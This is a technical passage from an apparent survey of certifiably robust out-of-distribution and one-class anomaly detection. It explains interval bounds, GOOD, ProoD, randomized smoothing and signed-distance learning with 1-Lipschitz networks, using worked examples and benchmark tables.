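The right-hand side increases with r, so bounding the confidence in a region only requires an upper bound on r there. This is easy because each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. By the triangle inequality, every image in a ball of radius R around an image x₀ is at least d(x₀, μ) − R (or 0, if this is negative) from the centre μ of a familiar Gaussian, and at most d(x₀, ν) + R from the centre ν of an OOD Gaussian. Putting these distances into the two mixtures gives an upper bound on the familiar density and a lower bound on the OOD density throughout the ball.

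For example, suppose there are ten classes and a single input coordinate, and each density is one Gaussian centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The ratio is then r = 2·exp(−3x²/8), and the confidence at x = 4 is at most 10.4 percent. For the whole interval from 3 to 5, the ball formula gives a limit of 40 percent, although calculating the limit from r at each point gives at most 15.8 percent. The formula is loose because it assumes the input can move towards the familiar centre and away from the OOD centre at the same time, which is impossible when the centres coincide.

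The confidence approaches 1/M far from the training data only if every OOD Gaussian is wider than every familiar one. The familiar density then falls faster with distance, and r goes to zero. If the widths were reversed, r would grow without limit and the confidence would approach that of the overconfident softmax output. Meinke and Hein therefore force the OOD widths to be at least twice the largest familiar width during training.

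Their theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is nearly uniform. In the example, the confidence is below 11 percent beyond 3.7 units. With the same two Gaussians in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 75 standard deviations of the familiar Gaussian. Typical samples from that Gaussian lie about 55 standard deviations from its centre.

Meinke and Hein tested the guarantee on 200 images of random noise. For each image, they computed the largest surrounding ball in which their model's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform value. They then ran a strong attack on ten detectors within that ball. On unaltered noise, the AUROC was 0.968 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.988 for a network with outlier exposure, which trains for uniform predictions on a large set of OOD photographs. Under attack, both fell to zero, meaning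 every attacked noise image got a higher confidence than every in-distribution image. The AUROC under attack was still 0.999 for ACET and 1.000 for Meinke and Hein's model. Their model's test error was 5.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the ordinary network.

The comparison favours their model, since its own certificates determined where the attacks took place. The group's next paper found that the guarantee proves nothing on any of the test sets, including noise, when an attacker may change every pixel a little. One probable reason is that the distance measure d gives more weight to changes in directions where the training images vary less. A pixel change of the same size can count up to 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another, so a neighbourhood that looks tiny to a person can be very large by this measure.

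### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead computed bounds for the classifier itself. Each neighbourhood contains every image whose pixel values are all within ε of the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation passes this range through the network layer by layer.

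Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g = h₁ − h₂,

where g is the gap between the logits of two classes. For the input (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the calculation is as follows:

1. The input x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
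3. The gap g is at most the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂, which is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. It is at least 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

The confidence in class 1 is 60 percent at the input and provably at most 69 percent anywhere in the neighbourhood. The true maximum is 65 percent, since g equals 2x₂ here and can't exceed 0.6. The bound is too high because step 3 uses x₁ = 0.7 for one hidden unit and x₁ = 0.5 for the other. In larger networks, the same rule applies to every layer. For an upper bound, positive weights multiply the upper ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights multiply the lower ends. The errors add up with depth, so the method works best on fairly shallow networks trained to keep the bounds tight.

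### Local and global limits on change

Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds both limit how much an output can change within a region. A Lipschitz constant is global, so the same number applies around every input, whereas interval bounds are local and must be recomputed for each one.

Each layer in the tiny network has a spectral norm of √2, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Changing both inputs by 0.1 moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.14, so g can rise by at most 0.28. At (0.6, 0.2), this gives an upper limit of 0.68, which is tighter than the interval bound of 0.8.

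At the input (0.2, 0.6), the interval bound on g is 1.0, which is exact, while the Lipschitz bound is 1.08. Throughout the neighbourhood, x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₂ is zero. The Lipschitz bound is looser because it uses a global constant, which has to allow for inputs where h₂ is active even if none are nearby.

For images, the conversion between distance measures also matters. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.55. If the gap between two logits has a Lipschitz constant of 10, it could grow by 5.5, enough to raise confidence from 50 to 99.6 percent.

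Both kinds of bound limit how far confidence can rise from its value at a given image. If the confidence is already high there, a tight bound is no help. A certified detector therefore also needs training that lowers the confidence on OOD images.

### GOOD: training on the bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues call their training method GOOD, for guaranteed OOD detection. It computes an interval bound on the gap between every pair of logits. If the largest of these bounds is u and there are K classes, the confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most exp(u)/K. With ten classes and u = 0.5, it is at most 16.5 percent.

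Familiar images get the usual classification loss. Each OOD training image adds the loss

log(u²/2 + 1).

The loss uses a logarithm because u can be enormous early in training. For u = 1,000 the loss is only 13. For small u the loss is close to u²/2, and it reaches zero only if all the logits are equal throughout the neighbourhood. Training also starts with a small ε and increases it gradually. The OOD training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of photographs.

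That collection includes pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, such as dogs. If GOOD forces confidence down around every image in the collection, it also loses confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. The variant GOOD-80 therefore applies the neighbourhood bound only to the 80 percent of OOD images in each batch where the bound is already lowest. For the rest, it uses ε = 0, which penalizes only the confidence on the image itself. GOOD-100 applies the neighbourhood bound to every OOD image.

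To evaluate a detector in the worst case, researchers replace each OOD image with the most confidently classified version in its neighbourhood and then compute the AUROC. They cannot find this version exactly, so they report an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC. The upper bound comes from an attack, which finds a high-confidence version but may miss the most confident one. The lower bound, called the guaranteed AUROC, comes from the interval bound, which is at least as high as the confidence of any version in the neighbourhood. The guaranteed AUROC is zero for a network without useful bounds.

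| Familiar / OOD images | ε | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / letters | 0.3 | Ordinary network | 99.4% | 0.880 | 0.314 | 0 |
| | | Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0 |
| | | GOOD-100 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.3 | Ordinary network | 99.4% | 0.980 | 0.342 | 0 |
| | | Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0 |
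| | | GOOD-100 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Ordinary network | 95.5% | 0.952 | 0.111 | 0 |
| | | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| | | GOOD-100 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Ordinary network | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| | | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
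| | | GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The digit classifier GOOD-100 was not trained on letters, but it distinguished them from digits with an AUROC of 0.990. A perfect score is impossible because some handwritten letters, such as l, look exactly like digits. GOOD-100's average confidence was 98.4 percent on digits and 27.1 percent on letters. An ordinary network's average confidence on letters was 91.5 percent, and outlier exposure reduced it only to 87.9 percent.

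However, this result is for unaltered letters, and the guarantee for altered ones is very weak. When each pixel can change by up to 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC is only 0.033, and an attack lowers the actual AUROC to at most 0.538. Training on the bound therefore seems to have improved detection of unaltered letters, even though the bound remained useless for letters.

The guarantee is much stronger for house numbers, where GOOD-100 has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 images and is also more accurate than the ordinary network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to tell apart. On this pair, GOOD-100 raises the guaranteed AUROC to 0.542, but its ordinary AUROC of 0.700 is worse than that of a network with no special training. GOOD-80 has a weaker guarantee than GOOD-100 but recovers most of the ordinary performance.

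Every method in the table reaches only about 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the networks are kept shallow to stop the interval bounds from becoming too loose. GOOD loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same design, but this design is several points less accurate than the residual networks that others use.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this cost by splitting the work between two networks. One is an ordinary classifier of any design. The other is a small discriminator, which estimates the probability p(in | x) that an image is familiar. Their method, ProoD, combines them as

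p(y | x) = p(y | x, in)·p(in | x) + (1/K)·(1 − p(in | x)),

which has the same form as the worst-case prediction that motivated SNGP.

Since the classifier's probability is at most 1, the confidence in a neighbourhood is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K)·(largest p(in | x) in the neighbourhood).

If interval bounds show that p(in | x) stays below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 28 percent whatever an attack does to the classifier's output, so only the discriminator needs a certificate. This five-layer network has a single output g, with p(in | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Its training therefore needs one bound per image, whereas GOOD needs a bound for every pair of classes. The loss is log(1 + exp(−g)) for a familiar image and log(1 + exp(ḡ)) for an OOD image, where ḡ is the upper bound on g in the neighbourhood of the image.

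Accuracy hardly changes because the formula multiplies all the class probabilities by the same factor and then adds the same constant to each, so the most probable class stays the same. Attaching a discriminator to a finished classifier leaves its accuracy exactly as it was. The main version keeps the discriminator fixed and trains the classifier through the combined formula, which changes accuracy slightly and gives stronger guarantees.

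The discriminator trains on equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, so it tends to give a low p(in | x) even to familiar ones. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant to g after training. Adding 3 multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by 20. This improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 0.726 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656, while the combined model had 0.983 and 0.533.

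The table compares ProoD with outlier exposure, which uses the same type of classifier. In all rows, ε is 0.01, and "Animals" stands for nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Familiar / OOD images | Outlier exposure: accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | ProoD: accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 94.91% | 0.911 | 0.009 | 94.99% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
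| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 77.25% | 0.923 | 0.000 | 77.16% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Animals / flowers | 97.10% | 0.969 | 0.002 | 97.25% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Animals / aircraft | 97.10% | 0.997 | 0.004 | 97.25% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

Accuracy and ordinary detection are about as good as with outlier exposure, so the guarantee barely reduces either. The values measured under attack are also very close to the guaranteed values, so the interval bounds are tight and more precise verification would do little to improve the guarantee.

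The guarantees are weak, though. A random score has a worst-case AUROC of 0.5, because changing the image can't affect it. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is below that for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and far below it for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Only the results on animals are clearly above it. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method could give a useful guarantee at a practical threshold. When the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images, ProoD gives no meaningful upper limit on the share of attacked OOD images that are also accepted.

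ProoD also prevents overconfidence far from the data by constraining all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The inputs to that layer are ReLU outputs, so they can't be negative. Along a ray from the origin, each of them eventually becomes linear, so it can only stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, g goes to minus infinity, p(in | x) goes to zero and the prediction becomes uniform. The same linearity makes an ordinary ReLU classifier overconfident in a class. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no output grows, but p(in | x) fell to zero along all 100 directions they found.

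### Detectors without certificates under attack

Uncertified detectors are fragile under attack. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked the OOD images, the familiar images or both, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), three times the limit in the ProoD experiments. Attacks on familiar images are meant to cause false alarms, which neither GOOD nor ProoD is designed to prevent. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

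| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE (adversarial training on both kinds) | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD (their own method) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on unaltered images and completely wrong when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. ATD trains a discriminator on robust features, using attacked images of both kinds and artificial OOD features from a generator. Its AUROC of 0.862 with attacked OOD images is much higher than anything ProoD guarantees on CIFAR-10, and ATD withstood larger changes to the images. But this AUROC is only an upper bound on the worst case, since a better attack could lower it.

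Such estimates have often turned out too high. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that some earlier tests attacked the classification and not the detection score. A defence called OSAD had an AUROC of 0.813 under an attack on its classifier, but only 0.544 under one on its detector. Training for low confidence can also make a network completely flat around OOD images, which leaves the usual attacks without a gradient to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points and also transferred attacked images from other models. Using attacks adapted in this way, Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and a similar method, ATOM, were much less robust than an earlier paper had claimed. A certificate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how good the attack is.

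### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds become useless in large networks, so later work has tried other routes to a certificate. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used an explicit Lipschitz constant. They average a classifier's predictions over many copies of the image with random noise added, a technique called randomized smoothing. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged class probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most

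√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

under Euclidean distance, whatever the original network looks like. The reason is that a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. More noise gives a smoother classifier but also makes the images harder to recognize.

From this constant, Franco and colleagues derive a certificate for an image whose averaged confidence p is above 1/2. Within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the confidence is at most

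p + 0.80·Φ⁻¹(p).

The limit is 0.80 for p = 0.6 and 1.12 for p = 0.7. It exceeds 1 from about p = 0.67, so it does not constrain a probability beyond that point. The theorem also does not cover images with a confidence below 1/2, which are the ones a detector would reject.

This restriction comes from the choice of radius. The Lipschitz constant itself limits the confidence to p + 0.80·(distance/σ) for any starting confidence p, so an image with a confidence of 0.2 provably stays below 0.4 within a distance of σ/4. The constant could be half as large, because the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is symmetric around zero.

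The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one. In practice, it holds only with high probability, because the average is computed from a finite number of noisy copies. Using many copies takes a lot of computation, but the method works for networks of any size without retraining.

The full method, DISTRO, combines a certified discriminator like ProoD's with an OOD detector and a diffusion model that removes noise from the image before classification. It therefore keeps ProoD's guarantee far from the data and classifies familiar images more robustly. Franco and colleagues report that DISTRO's average across all their detection measures was about 13 percent higher than that of earlier approaches on CIFAR-10 and 5 percent higher on CIFAR-100. A network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 needs no noise, and *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function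 using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) computes a guaranteed AUROC directly from such a network's scores.

### The limit of a certificate around one image

A certificate for a known OOD image limits confidence only near that image, so the detector may still accept an unrelated OOD image. For example, if an animal classifier gives a picture of a flower 12 percent confidence, a certificate can prove that no slightly altered version gets more than 25 percent. A different flower may still get 95 percent without any attack. A valid upper bound around that second flower must then be at least 95 percent, which is too high to be useful.

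ProoD's ordinary AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 0.898, so in about 10 percent of pairs the unaltered CIFAR-100 image gets a confidence at least as high as the CIFAR-10 image. Meinke and colleagues note that an AUROC for the worst image in the whole OOD dataset would be close to zero, since a single high-confidence image is enough to bring it down. The guaranteed AUROC instead takes the worst case only within each image's neighbourhood and then averages over the dataset.

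Checking more images can't extend the guarantees to every possible image. For images of CIFAR-10's size, that would take 50³⁰⁷², or about 10⁵²¹⁹, neighbourhoods of ε = 0.01. The guarantees far from the data cover infinite regions, but most of these regions contain no valid images.

In use, a system also receives images without knowing which are OOD. If the bound for an image is low, an attacker can't get it accepted by making small changes, because none of them can produce high confidence. If the bound is high, the image may be familiar, or it may be an OOD image that the detector has missed. The guarantees therefore protect correct rejections from small changes, but whether the detector rejects new kinds of OOD images in the first place depends on how well its training generalizes to them. GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO all learn to reject OOD images by training on a large collection of them, and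 the ProoD paper lists the need for a suitable collection among the method's limitations.

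## Learning the distance to the data's boundary with a 1-Lipschitz network

A detector doesn't need a collection of OOD images if it generates its own counterexamples, as in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023). The paper addresses one-class classification, where every training example counts as normal and the model has to reject everything else. Its method, One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF), trains a network with a single output to estimate how far an input is from the edge of the normal data.

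### The signed distance function

Let X be the region where normal inputs can occur. The signed distance S(x) is the distance from x to the boundary of X, taken as positive if x is inside X and negative if it is outside. If the normal data fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, then S(x) = 1 − ‖x‖, which is 1 at the centre, 0 at the edge and −2 at a point 3 units from the centre.

This function is 1-Lipschitz. If two points x and z are on the same side of the boundary, one route from x to the boundary goes through z, so x is at most ‖x − z‖ further from the boundary than z is. The same holds with x and z exchanged. If the points are on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point b. Their signed distances then differ by the sum of their distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − b‖ + ‖b − z‖ = ‖x − z‖.

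The signed distance depends on where normal inputs can occur, not on how often. An input that occurs once in a million cases counts as normal if it lies inside X. If the normal data form a thin sheet, as images are often assumed to, X has no interior. Every normal input then has a signed distance of 0, so the score can't single out typical examples.

### A certificate from one score

Suppose a network f is 1-Lipschitz, accepts inputs with a score of at least 0 and gives x a score of −0.5. For any change δ,

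f(x + δ) ≤ −0.5 + ‖δ‖,

so no change smaller than 0.5 can get the input accepted. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the safe distance is 0.5/L. The certificate takes one pass through the network, with no need for the layer-by-layer ranges of interval bounds.

A large score is little evidence that an input is far from a boundary unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 between its top two logits, but changing the image by about 0.07 closes the gap. The other classifier, a 1-Lipschitz network, is guaranteed to keep its prediction for any change smaller than about 0.24.

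The certificate holds for any 1-Lipschitz network, even an untrained one. Brau and colleagues stress that it shows a decision is stable but not that it is correct. For example, a network that outputs −0.5 for every input satisfies the certificate, but it rejects all the normal data along with everything else and has an AUROC of 0.5.

Whether the score equals the signed distance to the data's edge depends on training. The absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score never exceeds the distance to the network's own boundary, the set of inputs where the score is 0. For the score to match the distance to the data's edge, it must also change at the full rate of 1, and the network's boundary must lie on that edge. For the disc, the function 0.1·(1 − ‖x‖) has the right boundary but gives a point 3 units from the centre a score of −0.2 instead of −2, so its certificate is ten times too small. The function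 5 − ‖x‖ has the right slope but accepts everything within 5 units of the centre instead of 1.

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that a 1-Lipschitz function can still reproduce the decisions of any two-class classifier, provided that the inputs assigned to each class form a closed set. The proof uses the signed distance function.

### Orthogonal layers

To reach a slope of 1, a network must not lose slope from layer to layer. Spectral normalization can't ensure this, since it limits only the largest singular value. OCSDF therefore uses orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. All their singular values are 1, and they leave lengths unchanged, because

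‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix, and the Björck algorithm turns it into a nearly orthogonal one by repeating

W ← W + ½·W(I − WᵀW).

Each round replaces a singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. No starting value between 0 and 2 ends above 1, so the Lipschitz bound holds even if the iteration stops early. Power iteration can instead leave singular values above 1, and Brau and colleagues warn that this makes certificates too large.

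ReLU would undo part of the benefit because it flattens all negative inputs. OCSDF instead uses GroupSort, which splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group, so that (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). This is enough to represent some signed distances exactly. If the normal data fill the interval from −1 to 1, the signed distance is 1 − |x|, and a small network can compute it as follows:

1. Multiply x by the unit vector (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives (x/√2, −x/√2).
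2. Sort the two numbers, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Take the dot product with (−1/√2, 1/√2) and add 1.

This network maps x and −x to the same output, so it has no lower Lipschitz bound, unlike the networks with both bounds built in. Giving both points the same output is harmless here because they are equally far from the boundary.

Orthogonal convolutions are much harder to build. Béthune and colleagues report that they had difficulty getting the average slope of their image networks above 0.3, so the scores on images can't be accurate distances.

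### A loss that rewards large scores

OCSDF labels normal examples y = 1 and artificial negative examples y = −1. The loss for one example is

λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x).

The first term penalizes scores on the wrong side of a margin m. The second rewards scores for being farther on the right side. With λ = 100 and m = 0.05, a normal example has a loss of −0.5 if its score is 0.5, 1.97 if its score is 0.03, and 55.5 if its score is −0.5.

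An unconstrained network could keep lowering this loss by scaling up its scores without limit, but a 1-Lipschitz network has to use the steepest slope allowed. The paper's main theorem is that if the negative examples fill the surrounding space up to a distance of 2m from the data, the best 1-Lipschitz function is S(x) + m on both the data and the negatives. For small m, this is almost exactly the signed distance.

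The theorem is stated for any positive λ, but it can fail when λ is small, because a function can then gain more from large scores elsewhere than it loses by violating the margin at a few points. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) proves a similar theorem that requires the margin penalty to be exactly zero. The experiments with OCSDF used λ from 100 to 1,000, so the failure at small λ probably matters little in practice.

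### Generating negative examples

Random noise is a poor source of negative examples for images. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a noise image typically lies about 32 units from an all-black one, while the margin for handwritten digits was only 0.79. A network can separate noise from digits without learning where the digits end. OCSDF therefore moves the noise towards the current boundary:

1. Draw a random point z from a box that contains the data, and a random number η between 0 and 1.
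2. Compute the score f(z) and its gradient g.
3. Move z by −(η/T)·(f(z) + m)·g/‖g‖², towards the inputs with a score of −m.
4. If z has left the box, return it to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been T moves, and use the result as a negative example.

The network then trains on the normal and negative examples, and the improved network generates new negatives. If a negative lies outside the data but has a positive score, training lowers the score there and the boundary tightens. Some negatives may land among the normal data, but Béthune and colleagues assume that real examples outnumber these enough to outweigh them.

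As printed, the procedure also stops short of its target. Each of the T moves covers a fraction η/T of the remaining gap, so if the score rises linearly, four moves with η = 1 close only 68 percent of the gap and 16 moves close 64 percent. Some random points start near the data in a table with few columns, but practically none do in image space, so there may be few negatives near the true boundary there.

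The theorem also assumes that the network trains fully before each new set of negatives. This is slow, so the experiments on tables and images used only a few training steps between sets. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that this faster version loses the theorem's guarantee. The certificate is unaffected, because it depends only on the layers.

On five two-dimensional toy datasets, including two moons, the method's scores were close to the signed distance. An ordinary network trained on the same kind of negatives had slopes of at least 27 to 1,421, depending on the dataset, and its scores quickly exceeded 1,000 in absolute value.

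### Results on tables of measurements

Béthune and colleagues tested OCSDF against 14 other methods on 19 tabular datasets. Its average rank was 7.1 out of 15. Isolation forest, which isolates points with random splits of the data, had the best average rank, 4.5. The nearest-neighbour method and Deep SVDD, which trains a network to gather the normal examples around a single point, had average ranks of 7.8 and 11.2. The table gives AUROCs for six of the datasets.

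| Dataset | OCSDF | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.991 | 0.696 | 0.996 | 0.521 |
| Vowels | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.739 | 0.525 |
| Breast cancer | 0.826 | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.657 |
| Network connections (http) | 0.675 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.690 |
| Digit measurements | 0.510 | 0.417 | 0.709 | 0.389 |
| Speech | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.534 |

OCSDF came last of the 15 methods on the speech data, and its results on the network connections varied by 0.37 between runs. Its overall rank is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried four margins on each dataset and reported the one with the highest AUROC. Choosing the margin this way requires labelled anomalies, which a real user doesn't have. The researchers give no certified results for these datasets.

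The training data in this test included the anomalies, unlabelled, so distance can be an unreliable score even when a method measures it exactly. If many anomalies resemble one another, each has close neighbours in the training data and looks normal. This probably explains the nearest-neighbour method's AUROC of 0.034 on network connections. When OCSDF trained on normal examples only, its AUROC rose slightly on some datasets, such as from 0.947 to 0.961 on vowels, and fell on others.

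### Certified AUROC

For images, the paper also reports a certified AUROC. An attacker who may move every input by a distance of ε can lower a normal input's score by at most ε and raise an anomaly's by at most ε. The order of the pair is therefore safe if the scores differ by more than 2ε, and the certified AUROC is

P( f(normal) − f(anomaly) > 2ε ).

Suppose two normal inputs score 0.4 and 0.1, and two anomalies score 0 and −0.3. All four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. For ε = 0.1, the difference has to exceed 0.2, which fails only for the pair 0.1 and 0, so the certified AUROC is 0.75. (The formula printed in the paper shifts the normal scores up instead of down, so the certified AUROC would rise with ε. The reported values fall, as they should.)

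A constant score has a certified AUROC of 0 because all its differences are 0. Unlike the guarantees for GOOD and ProoD, this one also covers changes to normal inputs.

### Results on images

In the image experiments, one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 is normal and the other nine are anomalies, and the scores are averages over the ten choices of normal class. On unaltered MNIST digits, OCSDF had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.948 for Deep SVDD and 0.923 for isolation forest. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 0.574, while Deep SVDD and a one-class support vector machine, an older kernel method, both had 0.648.

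The "attacked" values in the next table come from one trained model per class. The columns give ε, the Euclidean size of the change to the whole image.

| Data and measure | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: OCSDF, certified | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| MNIST: OCSDF, attacked | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| MNIST: Deep SVDD, attacked | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.845 |
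| CIFAR-10: OCSDF, certified | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10: OCSDF, attacked | 0.590 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.539 |
| CIFAR-10: Deep SVDD, attacked | 0.544 | 0.465 | 0.284 | 0.092 |

The largest of these changes, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by only about 0.005, half the limit in the ProoD experiments. Yet the certified AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 0.5 for all but the smallest change.

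On digits, the attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for, probably in part because the networks have a low slope. The certificate assumes the score can change by the full size of the attack, but with a slope of 0.3 it changes by less than a third of that. The guarantee also varies greatly between digits. At the largest attack size, the certified AUROC is 0.962 when the normal class is the digit 1, but 0.141 when it is the digit 2.

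OCSDF's clear strength on CIFAR-10 is robustness. The largest attack reduced Deep SVDD's AUROC to 0.092 but OCSDF's only to 0.539. Even without an attack, however, OCSDF averaged only 0.574, and it was near chance when the normal class was deer (0.494) or horses (0.495). Tuning the margin separately for each class raised the average to 0.621, but Béthune and colleagues consider this unfair because it uses knowledge of the other classes. When they trained OCSDF on photographs of cats and tested it on dogs, the AUROC barely exceeded 0.55.

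### When the distance itself is wrong

Better training would not solve this problem, because a perfectly trained network would output the exact signed distance in pixel space. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it 5.5 units, although the image still shows the same thing. Changing every value in an 8 by 8 patch by 0.3 moves it only 4.2 units, although the patch might contain an animal's head. Brightening the image therefore counts as the larger change when distance is measured in pixel space.

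The best CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. OCSDF scored 0.682 on airplanes and 0.686 on ships, which often appear against large areas of sky or water. Raw pixel values carry some information about these backgrounds. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance is often meaningful for tabular data but not for images, and they leave better distances to future work.

Many detectors instead measure distance between features or logits. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of such methods, researchers often prefer the Mahalanobis distance to the Euclidean distance because it accounts for the covariance of the training data. OCSDF could also run on features, but its certificate would then cover changes to the features rather than to the image, as is the case with LipB-ViT's bounded head.

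### Follow-up work on shapes

Euclidean distance does have the right meaning for physical objects. Coiffier and Béthune used the same loss to learn the signed distance to curves and surfaces in two and three dimensions. They could compute whether a point was inside or outside a shape, so they sampled both kinds of point directly and didn't need the procedure that moves noise towards the boundary.

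In one test, Coiffier and Béthune sampled 100,000 points around a model of a handle and compared each network's output with the true distance to the surface that network had learned. Their 1-Lipschitz network never overestimated the distance, while the unconstrained ones sometimes did. The constraint alone guarantees that the network won't overestimate, but how well the learned surface matches the object depends on training. The researchers found a trade-off between an accurate surface and accurate distances far from it.

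A smaller margin m gives a more accurate surface but makes training less stable. Coiffier and Béthune cite a proof that the complexity of the set of functions a network must choose from grows as (1/m)ⁿ in n dimensions. Halving the margin multiplies this complexity by 8 for a three-dimensional object and by about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image of a digit. This is a worst case, but it helps explain why success with shapes doesn't carry over to images.

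*Memoryless Multimodal Anomaly Detection via Student-Teacher Network and Signed Distance Learning* (2024) uses signed distance to find defects in manufactured objects. It trains one model per object category and uses each scanned point's distance to the learned surface as the anomaly score. A dent moves points off the surface, so here a large distance is direct evidence of a defect.

Deep 1-Lipschitz networks can also come close to the useless constant function in practice. *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two common kinds of layer, the outputs of deep networks decay towards zero at the start of training. Coiffier and Béthune used one of these kinds in 20-layer networks that trained successfully, so the decay doesn't necessarily prevent training. OCSDF uses a different kind, orthogonal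 layers.

### Other routes to robust anomaly detection

Later detectors for defects in product images rely on stronger image models instead of a Lipschitz network. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to a detector based on a diffusion model. It reports a certified AUROC of 0.982 on one image category, grids, for changes of size 0.2. Certifying against larger changes would need more noise, which can hide the defects.

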